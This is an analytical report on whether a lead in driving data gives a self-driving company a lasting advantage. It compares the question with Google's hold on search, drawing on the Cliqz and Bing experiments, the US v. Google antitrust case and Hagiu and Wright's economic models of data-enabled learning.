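# Whether a data lead in self-driving lasts: a comparison with search engines and other winner-take-all markets

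## The claim that more driving data means a lasting lead

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person. Engineers used to write much of the software as rules, but now they mostly train a model on recordings of driving. Many of those recordings come from the company's own vehicles, so a company with more cars on the road can collect more training data. Many investors and some analysts conclude that the firm with the most driving data will stay ahead for good, as Google has in web search.

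If more driving data does mean a lasting lead, most carmakers will end up depending on one or two firms for self-driving software, and those firms will set the terms. Otherwise, carmakers will shop around for the software much as they do for brakes and airbags, or build their own.

In autumn 2026 carmakers were still acting as though they had a choice of suppliers. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years* (Lambert, 2026) reports a production contract between Mercedes-Benz and Wayve, a London start-up. Volkswagen has also picked Wayve, after seeing systems from more than ten suppliers, according to IT之家's *消息称Wayve将为大众供应自动驾驶解决方案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a story in the German newspaper Donaukurier. Wayve had by then raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Other carmakers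 are building on technology from the chipmaker Nvidia, and IAA Mobility's *Nvidia Massively Expands Global Partner Network for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists BYD, Geely and Nissan among them. These plans for future cars show that suppliers are competing for contracts, but not that several of them will have a system good enough to drive alone. According to S&P Global's *Nvidia Alpamayo democratizes autonomy and shifts value away from in-house stacks*, a shared platform gives a carmaker speed and scale, but the carmaker may lose control over what sets its cars apart.

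### How a self-driving system learns from its fleet

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are ride-hailing cars that drive without a human driver. The cars use cameras to read signs and traffic lights, lidar to measure shape and distance by timing laser pulses, and radar to measure the speed of other objects. Radar also works through rain and fog. Before opening in a new area, Waymo maps the streets, including kerbs and lane markings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this map a "prior", a starting picture that the car compares with what its sensors detect. The car can then use its computing power for whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

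The software has to work out what is around the car, predict what everyone else on the road will do, and choose a path. In the simplest form of training, engineers give the model a recorded scene, compare the path it proposes with what a good driver did, and adjust the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference, repeating this an enormous number of times. Tesla trains a single network that runs from the camera images to the controls, as its head of self-driving software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Waymo also trains its model as a whole, but keeps readable intermediate steps, such as a list of nearby objects, so that a separate safety layer can check each planned path before the car follows it.

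After launch the fleet keeps supplying material. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lays out the cycle:

- An automated "critic" goes through the driving logs and flags moments when the car drove poorly.
- Waymo generates a better way of handling each of those moments and adds it to the training data.
- The retrained model drives in a simulator, where the critic checks that the fix works.
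- If the model passes a safety review, Waymo installs it in the cars.

This last step makes a fleet very different from a population of human drivers, because when one car encounters a strange junction, every car later handles it better.

Waymo also trains its model without new driving, through reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo says it has driven more than 20 billion miles in simulation and more than 200 million on real roads. Renting computers is far easier than putting thousands of cars on the road, so the more learning happens in simulation, the less a fleet should protect its owner from rivals. It is hard to say how much less, because a realistic simulator is itself trained on recorded driving.

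### Supervised miles and driverless miles

Waymo and Tesla both claim a lead in data, but they collect different kinds of data. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automation into six levels according to what the human and the system each have to do. At Level 2, the car may steer and brake while a human supervises and stays responsible. This is driver assistance, and SAE (2022) states in a chart of the levels that "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes the company's main product as requiring active supervision and not making the car autonomous, which puts it at Level 2 despite its name. Robotaxis belong at Level 4, where the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as a particular city, and no one on board has to be ready to take over.

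Driver assistance produces many more miles, because customers buy the cars and supervise them without pay. Tesla's supervised fleet has passed 10 billion miles. But drivers interrupt most mistakes, so the recordings show that something was going wrong but not how it would have ended. Waymo argues that people "unconsciously smooth over" situations that a car would otherwise have to resolve on its own, and that there is no substitute for fully driverless miles. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, a notice for a series of recruiting talks, describes a simulator that partly addresses this problem by recreating the moments when drivers intervened, so that engineers can run the scene again.

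Each company's theory of which miles count favours the miles it has, so neither company's view is strong evidence on the point. Raw totals can also mislead. Elluswamy said Tesla's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, or a little under an hour a day for each of the roughly five million customers Tesla mentions, so the figure appears to include everything the fleet drives. Tesla trains on only a selection of this.

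### A large lead and a lasting one

A data moat is a lead in data that keeps rivals from catching up even when they have money and skill. The usual explanation for how one forms is what Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, call data-enabled learning. A company improves its product with data from its use, the better product attracts more customers, and they bring more data. Hagiu and Wright give self-driving systems, including Waymo's, as an example.

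People often call this a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as the telephone did. Casado and Lauten (2019), in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, object to the comparison. Telephone users want to reach each other, so a rival with an identical telephone and no subscribers has nothing to offer them. Users of a product that learns from data mostly don't interact, so a rival that gets similar data some other way can offer the same thing. Casado and Lauten draw their evidence from the start-ups they invest in, which sell software to businesses, so it may not apply to cars. But Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, argue more generally that learning from data does not always create a network effect, and that when it does, the effect is usually weaker and locks customers in less.

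Strong network effects can produce a winner-take-all market, in which one firm ends up with nearly all customers, but a big lead in data may not. Suppose, for illustration, that driving software stops getting noticeably better after a billion miles of data. A firm with ten billion miles would then have no better a product than a firm with one billion, and it could keep its lead in miles forever without car buyers caring. The size of the gap today therefore matters less than how long a well-funded rival would need to build a product that customers consider as good, and whether the leader is still pulling ahead in the meantime.

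### Evans's two outcomes

Much of the debate still follows Benedict Evans's *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars* (2017), an essay written before any self-driving product was on sale. Evans asked where in the industry a winner-take-all effect could arise, and first ruled out several candidates. He expected sensors and batteries to become commodities. Large factories make them more cheaply, but no carmaker has to use a particular lidar because others do. Windows beat the Mac because developers wrote software for it, but he thought nobody would choose a car for its apps. Ride-hailing does have network effects, but Evans saw it as a separate layer, since a Lyft app could run in a General Motors car driven by a Waymo module. Tesla planned to bar owners of its self-driving cars from working for any ride-hailing service but its own, and Evans doubted that a small carmaker could enforce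 this.

That left the driving software, where Evans found two network effects, both in data. The first is in maps. Every self-driving car can update the map of the streets it drives on, so a company with 500,000 cars has more current maps than one with 10,000, and its cars run into fewer surprises. The second is in records of how people behave on the road. The software learns from these to predict what people will do next, and they also help indirectly by making simulations more realistic. Evans did not think a big fleet helped much with recognising objects, since a company can gather enough pictures of cyclists without one.

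He thought the map effect might not last, because cars could eventually learn to drive without prebuilt maps, as people do. The evidence so far is mixed. Waymo still surveys its cities in advance, though it now treats the map as one input among several. Tesla's system uses navigation maps and relies on its cameras, but a person still supervises most of the miles it drives.

Evans then asked who gets the data. A carmaker may feel that data from its cars belongs to it, but the company that makes the driving system needs that data to improve the system. So the carmaker's customers make the supplier's product better, and the supplier sells the improved product to every other carmaker too. PC makers were in this position with Microsoft. Evans said this was why most carmakers wanted to build the technology themselves. The Mercedes and Volkswagen deals suggest that some have since decided to accept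 the risk.

Evans's last question was how much data is enough. He thought that search seems to improve indefinitely, because an answer can almost always be more relevant, but that driving should have a ceiling. Once a car can drive in Naples for a year without getting confused, there may be little left to improve. If so, a large fleet might be a condition of entry that several firms can meet, rather than a barrier that keeps them out. Second-tier carmakers could even pool their maps, whereas BlackBerry and Nokia could never pool their users. Evans added that machine learning was changing fast and might come to need far less data.

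The ceiling is the most important idea in the essay and also the least secure. It means the leader stops pulling away at some point, but that point could be near or far. If a few hundred million miles bring a firm close to it, many firms will get there. If it takes a trillion, perhaps one will, and the market could stay concentrated for decades even with a ceiling. The Naples test is also too easy, because one car covers about ten thousand miles in a year, far too few to include many of the situations that are individually rare but together matter a great deal. Evans himself was unsure what "worse" self-driving would mean. It might be a slightly higher chance of dying, or only a car that pulls over more often and calls a remote operator for help, and customers would presumably pay very different amounts to avoid the two.

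He ended with a range of possible outcomes. At one end, five or ten companies have a working system, and carmakers buy it as a component priced much like anti-lock brakes. At the other, only Waymo gets it working and can dictate its business model to the industry, as Google did with Android.

### The case for concentration

Some of the arguments for the second outcome have little to do with learning. The National's *How driverless car makers could monopolise market* considers cars that communicate with each other to avoid crashes. Each car benefits from every other car it can connect to, so a big manufacturer might refuse to connect with rival makes and turn the market into a closed system like Apple's. At an assumed $10,000 a car and about 17 million new cars a year in the United States, the software alone would bring in $170 billion annually. The benefit of connecting to more cars is a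 network effect in the strict sense, but it depends on cars needing to communicate, and today's robotaxis can drive without doing so. Brad Templeton, who writes about robotaxis, thinks waiting times create the strongest pull towards monopoly. The company with the largest fleet is the most likely to have an empty car near you, even if every company's cars drive equally well.

Investors made the purest version of the data argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot so good and so cheap that American technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. Hetzner (2025), in *How Elon Musk built an AI moat around Tesla*, reported that analysts at the investment bank Piper Sandler thought Tesla should have escaped the sell-off, because chatbots learn from text on the internet, whereas Tesla learns from video recorded by its customers' cars. The analysts wrote, "In this regard,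 we think Chinese auto companies are laggards."

The distinction is sensible, and it explains why DeepSeek's success need not worry Tesla. But it establishes only that Tesla's data is exclusive. A moat also requires that rivals need similar data in similar amounts and have no other way to get it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has since made the claim harder to sustain. After the company missed its target of unsupervised driving by the end of 2025, he named 10 billion miles as the amount needed to do it safely, and the fleet has now passed that mark, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Electrek doubts that the round number changes much. But if a fixed number of miles were enough, it would be a condition of entry in Evans's sense. A rival with a fleet the size of Tesla's would reach 10 billion miles in under a year at the rate Tesla's fleet was logging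 in late April, 29 million miles a day.

Judging the claim means answering a series of questions:

1. How much of Google's hold on search comes from its click-and-query data, the records of what people searched for and which results they chose? If the answer is "not much", the analogy that made the claim plausible is in trouble.
2. Under what conditions does a lead in data feed on itself, and when does it fade?
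3. How much does driving still improve with more data, especially in rare cases?
4. How quickly does driving data lose its value as streets, vehicles and sensors change?
5. What can rivals use instead of a large fleet?
6. Regulators may set a safety floor, the minimum level of safety a system needs before it can operate or go on sale. Does the best system then earn more than one that merely clears it?
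7. What else could concentrate the market, even if data doesn't?
8. Does the market in late 2026 look like one that a data leader is closing off?

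## Checking how far data explains Google's hold on search

Google receives about 90 percent of web searches in the United States, and it has far more records of past searches than any rival. Data makes search results better, especially for unusual queries, but it seems to explain far too little of Google's share to support the prediction that a data leader will win in self-driving. People who make that prediction tend to treat Google's data as the cause of its share. Economists have run experiments that separate the two, and an American court heard ten weeks of testimony that bears on them.

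### How clicks improve rankings

A search engine copies web pages into a huge database called an index. When someone types a query, the engine finds the pages that match, ranks them and shows the top results. When the person clicks on a result, the engine adds that choice to its log of click-and-query data.

Suppose a hundred people search for "Boston tour". The engine puts sightseeing buses first and concert dates for the rock band Boston third, and seventy of them go straight to the third link. From these clicks alone, with no knowledge of music, the engine can move the concert dates up next time. It can do the same for similar queries, even ones with few clicks of their own. Engineers can also use the whole log of searches and clicks to retrain the ranking software, which improves results for queries that have nothing to do with Boston.

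Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the American antitrust case against Google, found that user data improves search at every stage, from choosing which sites to copy into the index to interpreting misspelt queries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). The brief is one party's account, but it cites Mehta's rulings page by page. Better results attract more users, who supply more clicks. They also bring in advertising money, which the search company can spend on engineers or on prominent placement in phones and browsers, attracting still more users. Mehta called this a feedback loop, "known as 'network effects'".

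This effect is less direct than the telephone's, because a stranger's search helps you only if their click improves a result you later look for. For the loop to work, extra clicks have to improve the results, and then people have to notice and change engines. The evidence for the first step is much better than the evidence for the second.

Google began its rise without using data from users' clicks. According to Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Yahoo led the market in the 1990s with a hand-sorted catalogue of websites. Google's original method ranked pages by the links between them. Google started using click logs only in 2001, and led the market by 2003. The episode doesn't settle much about whether a better algorithm can beat a data leader, because Yahoo wasn't using the kind of data that Google relies on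 now.

### An experiment that changed only the data

Comparing Google with a small rival can't isolate the effect of data, because the two also differ in software, index and engineering talent. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same queries repeatedly with the same software and index, varying only how much of its click log the software could use.

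Cliqz took all the queries that German users of its browser software had made in one week, on any search engine, and sorted them by popularity. It then drew 1,000 queries from each of five groups:

| Group | Average searches per week | Share of distinct queries | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most popular) | 72.1 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 20% | 18% |
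| 5 (rarest) | 1.0 | 75% | 56% |

For each of the 5,000 queries, Cliqz produced results at 12 levels of data, from the full log down to a thousandth of it. To imitate a smaller log, it reduced the clicks on each result in proportion and rounded down. A result with ten recorded clicks would have five at half the data, one at 10 percent and none at 1 percent. The researchers then checked how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's. For 493 of the queries, more than 500 people also rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine produced them.

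In the three more popular groups, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20 percent of its log. The raters thought these results were about as good as Google's, even though the overlap with Google's top five levelled off at about 65 percent for the most popular queries. A query often has more than one good set of answers. In the two rarest groups, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when the software had the full log. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. The two rarest groups made up 74 percent of all searches, so a small engine that does well on popular queries still does poorly on most searches.

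This is strong evidence that data improves search, because nothing else changed. The size of the effect is less certain. Klein and colleagues think they understated it, because Cliqz did not retrain its software on the smaller logs and because scaling every count by the same fraction avoids the noise of a log that really is small. But the rounding pushes the estimate up. A result with a single click drops out as soon as Cliqz removes any data, whereas it would usually survive in a random 90 percent of the log. Rare queries probably have many such results, so some of the improvement near the full log may come from the rounding. The comparison with Google avoids this problem and also suggests that data improves search, but its results may partly reflect differences in software. The experiment also could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data.

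The queries counted as rare here came up about once a week among Cliqz's users, who were a small slice of the German public. The same query might reach Google hundreds of times a week. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He et al., 2017) studied several hundred billion searches from two large engines and found that popular queries made up the majority of searches. The two findings are compatible if queries that are rare on a small engine are common on a big one. In that case, a rival's log would not need to be as large as Google's, only large enough that most of its users' queries were no longer rare.

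Klein and colleagues also compare their results with earlier work. One study, by He and colleagues, measured quality by the click-through rate, here how often people click on the top result. The rate rose with the number of past searches, but by less and less. Schaefer and Sapi (*Complementarities in Learning from Data*, 2023) found that more data improved results at Yahoo too, and that the engine learned faster when it could follow individual users over time. Neither study was an experiment, so some of the pattern could arise because queries with a long history are easier to answer anyway.

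Lei, Chen and Sen ran a randomised trial with a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using data from the market leader. When they cut off that data for some users, the average click-through rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent, a clear but not crippling loss. Unlike Cliqz's software, the Chinese engine's could adjust to losing the data, which is closer to what a real competitor would do.

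### Paying people to try Bing

Better results only widen a lead if people move to the engine that has them. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this in the spring of 2024 on American desktop users. They recruited 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who had a clear usual engine and kept the extension to the end. Before the experiment, 96 percent of participants did most of their searching on Google. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

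- A control group learned how to change the bookmarks in their browser, which has nothing to do with search.
- An "active choice" group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got step-by-step help with setting it.
- A "default change" group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody reminded them to switch back.
- A "switch bonus" group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice between the two engines.

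Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in the active choice group picked Bing. So most people stay on Google because they think they prefer it, not because changing a setting is a bother.

Many Google users became less sure of their preference after trying Bing. Of those offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and 33 percent of these kept Bing when the payments stopped. That is about 19 percent of everyone offered the $10, compared with 1.2 percent of those who chose a search engine without trying Bing first. People who took the $10 presumably disliked Bing less than those who refused, so we can't conclude that a third of all Google users would stay with Bing. In an exit survey, 66 percent of the people who had chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. Existing Bing users who spent two weeks on Google learned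 little new.

Inattention helped keep people in the default change group on Bing. Two months after the two days ended, 46 percent of those who had switched were still using it. When the researchers asked why, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of users never reconsider their search engine, so they stay with whichever one is the default.

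For some of the participants using Bing, the extension also secretly reversed the order of the links on every results page, putting the least relevant first. These participants rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, so quality may matter more than the estimate suggests. Still, reversing every page is a cruder change than any realistic shortage of click data would cause. In a passage that Allcott and colleagues quote, the court found that Google's own experiments had shown that a significant drop in quality would not cost it significant revenue.

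The researchers then estimated how much Bing would gain from Google's data. Using Bing's internal logs, they tracked how the click-through rate on queries new to Bing rose as it served more results and collected more data. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the data raised the rate by the same amount. They predict that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had Google's data. Google gets roughly fifteen times as many American queries as Bing, or just under four doublings, so each doubling would add about a third of a percentage point. The total gain is about 5.5 percent of Bing's starting rate, close to the 4.6 percent that the Chinese engine lost, though the two studies measured clicks on different things.

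Allcott and colleagues warn that this estimate rests on strong assumptions and is "more speculative than the rest of our findings". When they used it in their model of the market, giving Bing the data barely changed its share. Removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, but still left Google with about three-quarters of the market.

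Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, another had consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the logs. If anything, the Microsoft ties make the data estimate more believable, since a finding that Google benefits greatly from its data would have suited Microsoft better.

### How both studies can be right

Klein and colleagues conclude that rivals can't compete in search unless Google shares its data, though sharing alone probably wouldn't be enough. Allcott and colleagues conclude that sharing would do very little. Much of this disagreement disappears once you notice that they studied different rivals. Bing is the second-largest search engine in the United States and already has an enormous log. Cliqz was tiny. With logarithmic returns, a firm with a thousandth of Google's data is ten doublings behind, not four, and at a third of a point per doubling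 it would be missing more than three points of click-through rate. (That stretches Bing's curve a long way past the range where anyone has measured it, so it's only a rough guide.)

The two teams also measured different outcomes. Raters in the Cliqz experiment judged results they were shown. People in the Bing experiment could keep using whichever engine they liked, and most had little idea how good the alternative was. More data could improve the answers to most of an engine's searches without winning it many users. Klein and colleagues point out that Google, Bing and Cliqz ranked in the same order by quality as by market share, but with only three engines, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

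They also point to Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in OpenAI and built ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023. They treat this as a very large improvement in Bing's algorithm, yet global market shares hardly moved through September 2024. They take this as a sign that better technology can't make up for less data. But the field experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that people who never open Bing can't find out it has improved.

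The estimate of 1.3 points may understate what Google's data is worth. A click-through rate may hardly move when a good answer replaces a mediocre one, because people click either way. Mehta found that Google also uses its traffic to run large experiments on new features and to learn which advertisements people click on, which raises its revenue. The field experiment also left out phones, where Google's share is nearly 95 percent. The benefit of data could easily be two or three times the estimate. But given how little people reacted to upside-down results, the benefit would probably have to be far larger than that to account for most of Google's lead over Bing.

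### United States v. Google

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. U.S. law allows a company to gain a monopoly by offering a better product, but Google had broken the law through the contracts that made it the default search engine. In 2021 it paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion for default placement, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Roughly half of American queries came through these defaults, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and another 20 percent came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded, where Google is also the default.

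Mehta treated Google's data lead mainly as a result of the contracts. The defaults sent queries to Google and kept them from its rivals, which "persistently widen[ed] the data moat", he wrote in his later ruling on remedies. He found that Google received nine times as many queries each day as all its rivals combined, and that it had trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect.

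Seventeen years is about sixteen times thirteen months, and Google has about fifteen times Bing's traffic. The seventeen-year figure therefore reflects how much bigger Google is and doesn't measure how much worse the ranking would be with less data. Mehta's finding that even a little extra data can meaningfully improve a very small engine is more useful because it is about quality, and it fits the Cliqz results.

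Mehta did not treat data as the whole explanation. The barriers to entry he listed were capital costs, Google's brand and its control of distribution, and he wrote that the contracts were not the "sole reason" the monopoly lasted. His example of a failed entrant, Neeva, founded by a former Google executive, involves distribution as much as data. Neeva raised money, built its own index and could answer 60 percent of queries without outside help. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it had no efficient way to reach users.

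Google argues that it leads in search because it has the better product. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) describes the evidence in Google's opening brief. Google had about 80 percent of American searches by 2009, which it says was well before the conduct at issue in the case. It also has 80 percent on Windows computers, where the preinstalled browser defaults to Bing. When Mozilla switched the default in its Firefox browser to Yahoo in 2014, searches fell almost immediately, and Mozilla later went back to Google. Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from a Bing default, but Apple still expected to earn less than it did with Google.

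Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Google began paying Apple to be the default search engine in 2005, so its share in 2009 does not show what it could achieve without such deals. Many Windows users get to Google by downloading Chrome, where Google is again the default. Yahoo put more advertisements on its pages after the Firefox deal, which may have driven some people away. But the examples fit the field experiment, in which hardly anyone left Google when offered a free choice.

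Even if Google is right about all of this, it has answered only the argument about contracts. Its results may be better partly because of its data, so Google could win on quality and still have a data moat.

### The remedies and the appeal

Mehta entered his final judgment in December 2025. Most of it took effect on February 3, 2026, and it runs for six years. Google can no longer demand exclusivity, but it can go on paying to be the default as long as its partners are free to change the default every year. It also has to help companies that have a credible plan to compete in search and can keep the data secure:

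- It must give them a one-time copy of certain data from its search index.
- It must share data on how people use its results, such as what they click on and how quickly they come back, and keep the data coming.
- It must supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years. In the first year they can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of their queries, and after that the limit falls.

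Companies that make AI chatbots can qualify too. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban payments for default placement, though he said he might reconsider banning them if competition did not recover.

The judgment won't be a clean test of whether rivals can catch up once they have Google's data. The same rivals will also be getting finished search results from Google, and the default contracts are changing, so nobody will be able to credit a gain in market share to the data alone.

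Google asked the district court to suspend its duties to share data and supply results while it appeals. Mehta denied the request as premature because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of eligible competitors were all "far from established", PPC Land reports. The details remain in dispute, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint to the district court that the enforcers want measures that go beyond the court's order.

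Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole judgment reversed, arguing that "competition on the merits" is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the part that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states as saying that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its past violations. As a compromise, economists and other scholars have proposed letting Google pay for default status on only a fraction of devices, according to MLex's *Economists, scholars propose 'pay for half' remedy* (2026).

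As of December 5, 2026, the appeals court had not heard oral argument. The two sides had jointly asked to have it heard as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Mehta's findings stand for now, but a higher court could reject them.

The fight over payments for default placement probably matters more for Bing than the fight over data. Allcott and colleagues simulated several remedies for desktop search. A screen asking new Chrome users to pick an engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most would pick Google without having tried anything else. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but it would leave many people stuck with an engine they like less, at an estimated loss of $73 per person a year. The best option they found was to start everyone on Bing and offer a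 choice later, which would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. But a new entrant in Cliqz's position might well need the data first, and then a way to get people to try its search engine.

The two needs are hard to separate because each reinforces the other. The *Amicus Brief* from the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that supports stronger remedies, quotes Mehta's finding that Google's advantage in scale is "a key reason" why it is the only realistic choice as a default. Being the default then brings Google more scale. But this loop depends on a contract, so a court can break it by restricting the contract, without requiring anyone to share click data.

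### Why a high market share proves so little

A company with 90 percent of a market nearly always has the most data about that market, even if the data is useless. The best-selling brand of toothpaste has the most records of toothpaste sales, but nobody thinks the records cause the sales. So we can't tell, just from Google having both the most users and the most data, which produced the other. Its share would look much the same whether it came from better engineers, contracts, users who never try another search engine, or data on what users click.

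The same mistake is easy to make with cars. If one company comes to dominate self-driving, it will have the most miles, and people will point to the miles as the reason. To find out whether they are right, someone would have to hold the software fixed while changing the amount of data, as Cliqz did, and then check how much buyers respond to the difference.

Buyers of driving software may respond more to differences in quality than people who search the web do. Volkswagen looked at more than ten suppliers before it picked Wayve, whereas most Google users have never given Bing a fair trial. A carmaker that compares systems before signing a contract is unlikely to stay with one supplier because it is inattentive or misjudges the others. A leading supplier would therefore lack some of the protection Google has. But if more data does make one system clearly safer, that system should gain customers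 faster than a search engine with better results does.

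## Stating the claim as a model

For a data lead to last, data has to improve the product, buyers have to respond to the improvement, and the new customers have to bring in data faster than rivals can get it elsewhere. Economists have modeled these steps mathematically, with different results. In some models the firm with the most data wins for good, while in others a firm that starts behind can overtake it. The results differ mostly because of a few assumptions, some of which fit driving software much better than others.

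### Learning when firms can cut prices

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same buyers over repeated periods. Their products are vertically differentiated, meaning that every buyer would choose the same one if prices were equal. The firm that offers the better deal in a given period therefore sells to everyone in that period.

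A firm's product is worth *s + f(N)* to a buyer. The standalone value, *s*, doesn't depend on customer data and might reflect good sensors. The learning function, *f(N)*, depends on *N*, the number of periods in which the firm has already made sales. It never falls as *N* rises, and in the basic version it stops rising at some maximum.

Hagiu and Wright prove that one firm wins in every period, and they work out which one. Suppose that a firm makes all the sales from now on, and average the value of its learning over all future periods, with less weight on later ones:

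L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N+1) + δ² f(N+2) + …]

δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least the incumbent's L minus the entrant's L, which is the size of the data moat in dollars.

For illustration, suppose the leader's data adds $1,000 to the value of its software and the leader has nothing left to learn. A rival's data adds only $400 so far, and δ is 0.9. The outcome depends on how the rival's learning continues:

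| Value of the rival's learning from here | Rival's L | What the rival needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to $1,000 over 3 periods | $888 | To be $112 better in other ways |
| Rises steadily to $1,000 over 30 periods | $572 | To be $428 better in other ways |
| Rises steadily to $1,600 over 3 periods | $1,376 | To be no more than $376 worse in other ways |

In all three cases the rival's data is worth $600 less today than the leader's. When the learning curve is steep at first and then flat, as in the top row, a rival gets most of the benefit quickly and the moat is small. When learning is slow, the same $600 gap protects the leader much better.

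In the bottom row the rival has less data but more left to learn, perhaps because its software gets more out of each mile. It can win by selling at a deep discount, since each sale brings data that will earn it money later. The leader would learn nothing from the same sale, so its only reason to match the discount is to stop the rival from learning. The rival needs patient investors, because if δ were 0.5, its L would be only $750 and the leader would win.

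Data moats are possible in the model. If two firms have the same learning function and the same standalone value, the one with more data always wins. Hagiu and Wright assume that all buyers want the same thing, so the model can be used to work out which firm wins and by how much, but it doesn't predict that driving will end up with a single supplier.

The losing firm's offers limit what the winner can charge. As the winner pulls further ahead, that limit weakens and buyers can end up worse off, even though the firm that creates more value over time has won. Making the leader share its data doesn't always help buyers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data anyway has less reason to use discounts to attract customers. In the model, sharing hurts buyers overall when the entrant is strong enough to offer large discounts but not strong enough to win, and helps them when the entrant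 is too weak to discount much.

### Learning across users and within one user

The calculation above assumes learning across users, where data from one customer improves the product for everyone. Hagiu and Wright also consider learning within one user. For example, a smart thermostat learns when its owner likes the house warm, which doesn't improve the product for other customers. This gives the owner a reason not to switch but doesn't help the maker win new customers.

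Driving software learns mostly across users, because a fix for a strange junction goes out to the whole fleet. It may also learn within users, if a car picks up how its owner likes to park or take corners. Together, the two kinds of learning can produce a true network effect. Someone who expects to become attached to a product wants to choose the one that other people will choose, since that one will improve the most.

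The same thing happens when people buy a product once and it keeps improving while they own it, as a car does when it receives software updates. If everyone expects the incumbent to keep winning, that expectation may be enough to make it win, even when the entrant would have created more value.

Hagiu and Wright doubt that ordinary consumers think this far ahead about data, because the learning happens out of sight. Carmakers might, because they choose software for models they will sell for years and have engineers who can ask how fast each system is improving. A carmaker could reasonably prefer a supplier that other carmakers are also about to choose. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen both picking Wayve would be consistent with this, but also with Wayve simply having the best offer.

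### Seven conditions for a strong data lead

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright discuss seven factors that determine how much protection data gives. The table states each as a condition that favours the leader, with a rough judgement of how well driving software meets it.

| Condition | Example from another product | Driving software |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data adds a lot of value | Not smart TVs, where buyers care more about the picture than about viewing tips | Yes for driverless cars. Less so for driver assistance, which is one feature of a car among many |
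| Extra data keeps adding value | Not thermostats, which learn a household's habits quickly | Depends on how much rare cases matter |
| Data stays useful | Unusual search queries help to keep old data valuable | Uncertain, since streets and sensors change |
| Rivals don't have more left to learn | An entrant with a better algorithm may beat a firm with more data | Varies by rival |
| Rivals can't copy the improvements | Not visible software features. Better call-centre management is much harder to copy | Mostly yes, since watching a car drive well doesn't reveal how the software does it |
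| Rivals have no good substitute for the data | Not spam filters, whose makers can buy data cheaply | Disputed, because rivals can use simulators and test fleets |
| One customer's data helps other customers | Not thermostats | Yes |

A leader needs nearly all of these at once. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, accepts that a firm with unique customer data can be very hard to displace, but considers such firms rare. The Piper Sandler analysts were in effect arguing that Tesla is one of them.

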